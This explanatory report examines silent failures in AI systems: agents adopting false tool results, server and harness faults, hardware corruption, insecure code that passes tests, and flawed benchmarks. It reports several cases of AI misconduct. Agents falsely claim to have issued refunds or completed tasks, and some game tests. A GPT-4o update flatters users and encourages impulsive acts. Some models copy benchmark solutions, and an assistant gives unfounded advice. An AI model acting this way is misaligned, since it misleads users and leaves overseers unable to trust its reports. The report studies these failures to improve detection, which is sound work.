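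This defense works less well for stable facts and arithmetic. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving false search results. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. When given corrupted tool results, they reported the wrong number for 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

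The agents had often detected the conflict. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning text that two Qwen models produced before their answers. In the arithmetic runs where these models adopted a false result, the text mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across the search and arithmetic runs in which any of the 14 models adopted a false result, only 4.2% of the final answers contained a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%.

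On a subset of the search questions, four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted about half of the plausible false answers. Errors also accumulate when a task needs two tools. In tasks that combined a lookup with a calculation, mean accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

Prompt instructions helped only moderately. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75% to 70% in search and from 40% to 30% in arithmetic, averaged over six models. Telling them to inform the user about conflicts lowered it even less.

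The bookkeeper's assistant is in a worse position than the agents in these tests because the amount Halden Marine owes isn't in any model's training data. The assistant can't check €9,400 against what it learned in training, so it could detect the problem only from other evidence, such as a note in the reply that the list has two pages.

### Claims of success after a failure

An agent that changes things, for example by issuing a refund, also has to report whether the change took place. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied cases in which the agent claimed success and the database showed otherwise. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In 9,876 runs with models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the agents failed 1,730 times. The agent's last message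 claimed success in 616 of these failures, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs.

The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that this model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. A program labeled the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

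Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but in only 3% for the phone company. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, which may have kept the agent's claims accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the phone tasks differ in other ways and produced only 15 false claims.

A second dataset doesn't require interpreting phrases. In AppWorld, a test with simulated email, shopping and music apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes 3,120 runs that ended without a record, and it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Many of the false claims followed a series of calls that only read data, so the agent had never made the change it reported.

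In these cases, the claim of completion is a forged signal. Advani's data don't show whether the agent overlooked an error message, skipped a step or, as some models do, gamed the test.

A second language model is a poor safeguard if it only reads the transcript. Advani had five models judge whether the agents had succeeded and measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and no judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

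### Do models answer because training rewards guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because training and scoring reward guessing over abstaining. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained on many such scores should learn to guess rather than abstain.

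If this is the reason, models should abstain more often when the prompt allows it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* partly tests this with seven open models that had to count records through a faulty API. Even after a warning that a count had failed a check, the agents gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs. Briefly telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, although the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. A similar prompt without the warning changed almost nothing, since the agents then had no evidence of a fault.

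Sethi and colleagues found a similar effect. Telling the model to verify the tool's reply reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 6.5%. Requiring it instead to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before its answer reduced them to 0.9%. They also found that none of the standard prompts in nine frameworks for building agents specified what to do when a tool fails. Both experiments fit the guessing explanation, but they changed only the prompt. They show that models can abstain when the instructions provide for it, but not whether training created the habit of answering.

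A reward for guessing also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a balance after a timeout but often gave a dishonest response after a redacted value. A guess at the balance has almost no chance of being right in either case, so the reward should have had the same effect on both.

A general preference for answering is an even weaker explanation when an agent discards a correct answer. The models that Yang and colleagues studied would have earned credit on a test for reporting their own arithmetic, but they often reported the tool's wrong number. Six models adopted the corrupted output in 40.2% of cases when it came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The agents' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so the source of the output may not explain the whole gap. In search, the source made little difference.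 Still, the gap in arithmetic is hard to attribute to a general preference for answering, because the models answered in both conditions.

Agents may instead have learned to defer to tools because the tools in their training were nearly always right. The experiments don't test this directly, but Yang and colleagues did try to reduce the deference through training. They rewarded three open models for correct answers to search questions, with both true and false search results. Afterward, one model adopted false results less often, and the other two did so slightly more often. Their most consistent method, which trained the models to prefer a response that resisted a false result over one that adopted it, lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points. These were small training runs, so a developer with more data and computing power might do better.

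## How can a deployed model get worse without raising an error?

Even if both pages of invoices reach the model, the software or hardware that runs it can still make its answer wrong. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. The model server uses the weights to compute each token, and the harness decides what text the model receives. A fault in either the server or the harness can make answers worse without changing the weights, and every request still returns code 200 because the server produced an answer. Faults during training can do more lasting damage because they change the weights.

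### Three overlapping server faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a detailed account of such a case. In August and September 2025, three unrelated faults in the company's servers intermittently made the answers of its Claude models worse:

| Fault | Start | Models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 to 18 |
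| Nonsensical tokens got high probabilities | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |

Anthropic was preparing servers for a feature that let Sonnet 4 accept up to a million tokens of input. A routing error sent some ordinary requests to these servers, where they got worse answers. The error first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic unintentionally sent more of them there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

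The nonsensical tokens came from a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters when it deploys changes.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler bug was harder to find. To choose a token, the server computes a probability for every candidate. It keeps the most probable candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random, weighted by probability. At a setting called "temperature zero", it takes the most probable token instead. Both methods fail if the most probable token is missing. After "Halden Marine owes €14,", the token "500" might have a probability of 0.98, and without it the server can only choose among wrong numbers.

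The server computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the chip's arithmetic unit works natively with fp32, a more precise 32-bit format. By default, the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) may convert some operations to fp32 to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore use different values for the same probability.

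A server can discard the most likely token when two steps use different numerical precision. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4015, and one step stores that value in bf16. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can only represent numbers about 0.002 apart, so it rounds the value up to 0.4023. If another step works in fp32 and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4023, the server discards the top token because its fp32 probability is still 0.4015.

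Anthropic's engineers first noticed in December 2024 that the most probable tokens were missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for that case. In August 2025, they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed this solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method the server used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method should make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

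The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the server processes together). Its appearance also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were active. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

A workaround suppresses a symptom whatever its cause, so the engineers couldn't conclude that there was only one bug just because the symptom was gone. They would have needed to test the new code without the workaround, at production batch sizes.

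Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. User complaints prompted the investigation.

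### How many test questions would it take?

Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide the small drop in average accuracy that results from misrouting a small share of requests. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this rough calculation assumes that the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and that misrouting lowers this by 30 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points.

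Chance also moves the average. In a run of *n* questions, the measured accuracy has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*, or 0.16/*n*. The difference between two independent runs has about twice that variance, so its standard error (in statistics, the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.32/*n*). A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it exceeds two standard errors. The drop of 0.0024 equals two standard errors when

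*n* = 4 × 0.32 / 0.0024² ≈ 222,000 questions per run.

When 16% of requests go wrong, the drop is 4.8 points and the same formula gives about 560 questions, or about 600 after allowing for the faulty run's slightly larger variance. These sizes give only a 50% chance of detection, since the measured drop is smaller than the true one half of the time. An 80% chance takes about twice as many questions. So a nightly test with a few thousand questions would easily have detected the fault at its peak, but could have missed it for weeks before that.

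Giving both versions the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. In the ideal case, a prompt always gets the same answer from a healthy server, and the fault only ever turns right answers into wrong ones:

| Requests with the fault | Drop in accuracy | Questions per run, independent runs | Prompts, ideal pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
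| 0.8% | 0.24 points | 222,000 | 1,700 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | 560 | 80 |

Real models fall short of this ideal. If 10% of the answers switch randomly between right and wrong from one run to the next, the number of prompts needed rises from 1,700 to about 70,000. Pairing therefore works best when engineers also remove as much randomness as they can.

A test can't detect the fault, however many questions it includes, if its requests never reach the faulty servers, so it has to take the same path as production traffic. Testing each group of servers separately also helps. On the servers for long inputs, short test questions would have shown the full 30-point drop, and about 20 questions per run would have been enough. A long test conversation may stay on one server and reveal nothing about the others. Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

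### A harness that deleted the model's reasoning

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, but this time the servers were working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and related settings. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default level of reasoning and announced this in the product, but the other two changes silently made Claude worse.

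Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on each turn the model can see why it made earlier edits. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. By then the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation anyway, and a shorter history would make this faster and cheaper.

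A bug made the harness repeat the instruction on every later turn, so the server kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a tool call, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It continued to work, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also forced the server to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

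The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program on prepared tasks) and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

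Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is promising, but it comes from one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

The other silent change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, so Anthropic released the change on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

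If 3% means three points on a test with 80% accuracy, detecting the drop would take two independent runs of about 1,400 questions each. Chance alone would also produce about one difference of more than two standard errors in a set of 20 evaluations. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its evaluations, but the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Changes that don't appear in test scores can appear in logs of the model's behavior. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes it identifies.

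### Processors that calculate wrongly

A processor can also compute a wrong result and report no fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Data centers protect memory with error-correcting codes, but these codes don't check the arithmetic that produced the stored data.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from Google's data centers. It estimates that about 5,000 per million processors have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices.

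Defective AI chips in Google's training jobs produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computation, or about one every 1,100 hours. If one chip in a thousand were defective, a training run on 16,000 chips would include 16 defective ones, which together would produce a wrong output about every three days. The real rate should be lower, because operators remove defective chips when they find them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

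Testing before deployment misses many hardware faults. On one Google server platform, it caught only 12% of the defective machines that the company eventually identified. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The defective GPUs had normal temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts. One GPU made mistakes only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, which helps explain why a generic stress test can miss a chip that fails in real training.

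ByteDance now replays the real work instead. When a training job shows a suspicious symptom, its system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same training data. ByteDance has removed all uncontrolled randomness from its training, so healthy chips must produce bit-for-bit identical results. SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of these results, removes the group of chips whose results differ, and then replays the step in more detail to find the defective chip.

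SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production. Common hardware tools detected 30% of the confirmed cases, and a standard stress test detected 20%. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected all of them, but these cases appear to be the 40 it had already found, so the 100% figure excludes any defective GPUs it missed. It detected 91% of artificial faults. It also starts only after a visible symptom appears, and some corruption never produces one.

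### What corruption does to answers and weights

Meta points out that one defective chip can affect thousands of users while a model is serving them. A benchmark might reveal little of the damage. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a medical language model on 43 multiple-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. Flipping a single high-order bit in one computation changed the chosen letter in 5.8% of trials but changed the text in 84.9%. The model gives the letter early, before the error has spread. These were artificial flips in one small model, and a changed text isn't always a worse one, but a benchmark that scores only the letter would miss most of the changes.

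The usual warning sign in training is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service because of silent corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made any two healthy machines produce exactly the same results. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights gradually diverged.

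This drift often did no measurable harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, training it further for a particular task, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the healthy machine had used the training examples in a different order. But in one case the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model's accuracy on that task fell to zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. The study used single machines and fairly short training runs, so it can't show how often such failures happen in a large cluster.

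*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models during training to find which faults cause lasting damage. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier tokens the model pays attention to, barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Errors in several other parts caused a larger jump in the loss, which later training mostly corrected. An alarm that responds to such jumps would therefore tend to miss some of the most harmful errors. The experiment corrupted 100,000 values at a time, so it is better evidence of which parts are vulnerable than of the damage that real chips do.

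Recomputing a result can reveal an error that doesn't show in the loss. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare fingerprints. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step whenever an update to the weights looks suspicious. Both methods suit random errors that don't recur. Zheng and colleagues found that the errors of defective chips depend strongly on the input, so a defective chip could produce the same error twice. Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare group of chips repeat part of the work, which avoids this problem but costs more.

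### Silent errors in training software

Most silent training errors that developers report come from software. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 such errors with known causes from code repositories, forums and industry reports. User code and the training framework each caused 32% of them, and hardware caused 12%. Hardware faults may be underrepresented because they are harder to diagnose.

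One of the errors occurred in 2022, when Hugging Face was training BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 GPUs. The GPUs split the model's large layers among themselves, but each kept a full copy of certain small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but they drifted apart because a bug in the code that updates the weights applied a safety limit to these layers on the first GPU only. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The team discovered the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

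Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors early. It looks for violations of invariants, properties that every correct result must have. In the case of BLOOM, the invariant is that all copies of the same layer stay equal. TrainCheck works in four steps:

1. It records function calls and changes to the weights in training programs that are known to work, such as official examples.
2. It generates possible rules from templates and discards those that the records contradict.
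3. It works out when each rule applies. For example, copies must be equal only for layers that the GPUs duplicate rather than divide.
4. During a new training run, it checks the relevant values continuously and reports violations.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries, all of which the developers confirmed. This is good evidence that specific rules can detect errors long before they show up in the loss. But TrainCheck isn't meant to detect poor design choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate. Its rules also come from a limited set of examples, so a violation warrants investigation but doesn't prove there is a fault.

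### Comparing a served model with a reference

Engineers can also detect a fault by comparing a served model's answers with those of a reference implementation, a simpler and usually slower program trusted to run the same weights correctly. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to diagnose silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. One bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on a benchmark without triggering an error or warning. When asked for the total price of a food order, the model answered $29 in the reference program and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how vLLM restricted some layers to nearby text.

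Ekka sends the same prompts through both programs, matches their components and looks for the earliest point at which the results diverge. Since rounding also causes small differences, it runs the reference program a second time at high precision and calculates

error ratio = (server's distance from the high-precision result) / (reference program's distance from the high-precision result).

A ratio near 1 means the server's error is about as large as ordinary rounding error. If the ratio jumps at one component and stays high, that component is probably faulty. Ekka identified the cause on its first attempt for 80% of the real bugs in a benchmark, and it diagnosed four new errors that developers confirmed. But it needs the server's intermediate results, which customers can't access.

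Customers can still compare a service's answers with those of the original model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from commercial services and from the published weights of the same model. They then tested whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion about three times out of four. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution from Meta's published weights. A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or trained it further.

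A dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, which should make it harder to spot. The test ranks this answer among many answers from the reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks across many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. *AgentProv* (2026) tests models that call tools by offering several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and comparing how often the provider's model and the reference choose each one.

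These tests have trouble with rare faults. If only 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall distribution barely changes, and ten samples per prompt will usually miss the fault. The tests also need a reference, which outsiders don't have for a closed model like Claude. A customer can compare new answers with saved ones, but the comparison can't distinguish a fault from an intended update. In spring 2026, a direct test of Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the faulty instruction to delete reasoning came from the harness.

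## Why are tests, ratings and alerts misread?

An error signal can arrive intact and still mislead whoever receives it. A passed test means a program gave the expected results for the inputs someone chose, and a thumbs-up means a user liked an answer. People often conclude more, for example that the code is safe or that the answer was right.

### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

To find security holes that functional tests had missed, Bai and colleagues gave 150 Python tasks to their seven agent frameworks and put each result through four levels of checks:

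- **L0:** The code has no syntax errors.
- **L1:** It loads correctly, has the right structure and passes the available tests.
- **L2:** Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known security problems, finds nothing severe.
- **L3:** A risk score stays below a threshold. The score rises if, for example, text from a user can reach a dangerous command.

Code that passed L0 and L1 but failed L2 or L3 was a candidate silent failure. The runs produced 252 candidates. The first author reviewed them by hand and confirmed 170, including 39 in which the agent had attempted a relevant defense but left a plausible attack open. A second author independently judged a sample of 35 candidates and disagreed with the first about whether the weakness was real in five of them.

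In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could add commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Keeping an insecure call was the most common failure, with 42 cases.

Four of the frameworks divide the work among agents such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer. They produced 115 of the failures, in about 19% of their runs. The three single-agent frameworks produced 55, in about 12% of theirs. Reviewer agents rarely caught the problem. In one case, the planner left out the requirement to restrict users to files in a safe folder, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that its functions worked.

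On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks shared a model and received nearly the same prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the prompts caused the repetition. Bai and colleagues also chose later tasks to find particular kinds of failure, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work.

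Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results passed the functional tests, but even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks. The benchmark favors difficult vulnerabilities, so it probably overstates the problem in everyday code.

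Bai and colleagues suggest that agents may keep insecure calls because they treat the existing code as a model to follow. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Frontier agents writing server software produced less secure code next to insecure code than they did from scratch, and more secure code next to secure code. When they wrote from scratch, a general instruction to follow good security practice helped substantially.

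Functional tests can also miss functional faults if their inputs differ from real ones. In Wu's assistant, one set of tests used a heading format that the real program never produced. All 12 tests passed while users received three messages instead of four.

### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, to compare their models. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and its solution counts only if it passes hidden tests taken from the project.

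OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
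- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

One problem was to write a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed with an import error.

The 59.4% applies only to problems o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests partly caused the slow progress near the top.

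Some passes were also misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

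OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers counted 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

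OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests. But its audits also found memorized solutions and lenient tests, which make models look better than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models inflated their scores by copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

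### Good ratings for a worse model

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

OpenAI had run the new model on prepared sets of questions, including tests of its behavior, and the results were generally positive. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new model, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

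The warnings were vaguer. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. When the company had to choose, it relied on the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

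Anthropic's evaluations missed server faults partly because the results were noisy. OpenAI's evaluations had no questions about sycophancy, so adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped detect it.

The user ratings were genuine, but they were weak evidence of quality because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward in training. Training pushed the model toward answers that users rate highly, and the A/B tests then partly measured how users rated its answers. An agreeable model could score well in both training and the tests without being more useful.

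OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to this reward. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first account, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy.

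Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was that OpenAI let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their vague concern deserved.

### A blank result that looked normal

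If the invoice database returns an empty list for Halden Marine, the customer may owe nothing, or the assistant's account may lack permission to see its invoices.

Wu's longest silent failure, which lasted 60 days, involved this kind of confusion. Backups to an external drive were failing with the error "EPERM", meaning the operating system doesn't permit the operation. Over several weeks, Wu considered six explanations: the drive's format, file ownership, access lists, interference from a background program, locked snapshots and a loose connection. The data ruled out all six. Wu did repair a real fault in the file ownership, but the backups still failed.

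The actual cause was a privacy setting. On a Mac, programs started by cron, the system's scheduler, don't have full access to the disk by default. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools meant to list open files, access rights and snapshots. The diagnosis software recorded their blank output as "normal/empty", so a blank list of open files looked like evidence that no other program was using the drive, even though the tool had been blocked from checking.

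The operating system's log finally showed that the system had denied access. Wu changed the diagnostic tools to save their error messages separately and to record a denial as a separate type of result. Investigators can also test a tool by using it to look for something that must exist, such as a file they have just opened. If the tool returns nothing, its blank output elsewhere is not evidence that nothing is there.

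Weeks earlier, the assistant had answered an old alert with advice to change cron's full disk access setting. The advice happened to point in the right direction, but Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no evidence for it.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm's reliability depends on how common faults are, as well as on the detector. Suppose that a detector raises an alarm for 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones, the rates of an AI judge in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. If a share *p* of all runs is faulty, then

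share of alarms that are right = 0.824*p* / (0.824*p* + 0.139(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the results for 10,000 runs:

| Faulty runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Faulty runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 1,376 | 5.6% | 18 |
| 10% | 824 | 1,251 | 40% | 176 |
| 25% | 2,060 | 1,043 | 66% | 440 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. When only 1% of runs are faulty, clean runs outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

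This causes two misreadings. People who assume that 82.4% of alarms are right, because the detector catches 82.4% of faults, will overreact. People who have seen 17 false alarms for every real one may start ignoring them all, which would make the detector useless. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking all the alarms in the first row takes about 120 hours and finds 82 faults, or about an hour and a half per fault. That could be worthwhile if the faults are wrong invoices, but not if they are clumsy wording.

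Catching more faults would barely make the alarms more reliable. If 1% of runs had faults and the detector caught them all, but it still raised false alarms on 13.9% of clean runs, only 6.8% of its alarms would be correct. At its original detection rate, false alarms would have to fall to about 0.8% of clean runs for half of its alarms to be correct.

Tests with artificial faults can make a detector's alarms seem more reliable than they will be in use, because researchers often make faults common to have enough cases to study. For example, two-thirds of a detector's alarms might be right in a test where 25% of runs are faulty. In a product where 1% of runs are faulty, only about one alarm in 18 would be right, even if the detector's rates of missed faults and false alarms stayed the same. Those rates may also change, because real faults and requests differ from those in the test.

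### Who notices?

Readers caught roughly 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that an analysis hadn't arrived. Wu then spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, without writing any code, and this kept finding more failures than the automated checks did. Wu also had a language model criticize the previous day's output. It found some real problems, including two bugs in itself, but it also wrongly reported that a text was cut off.

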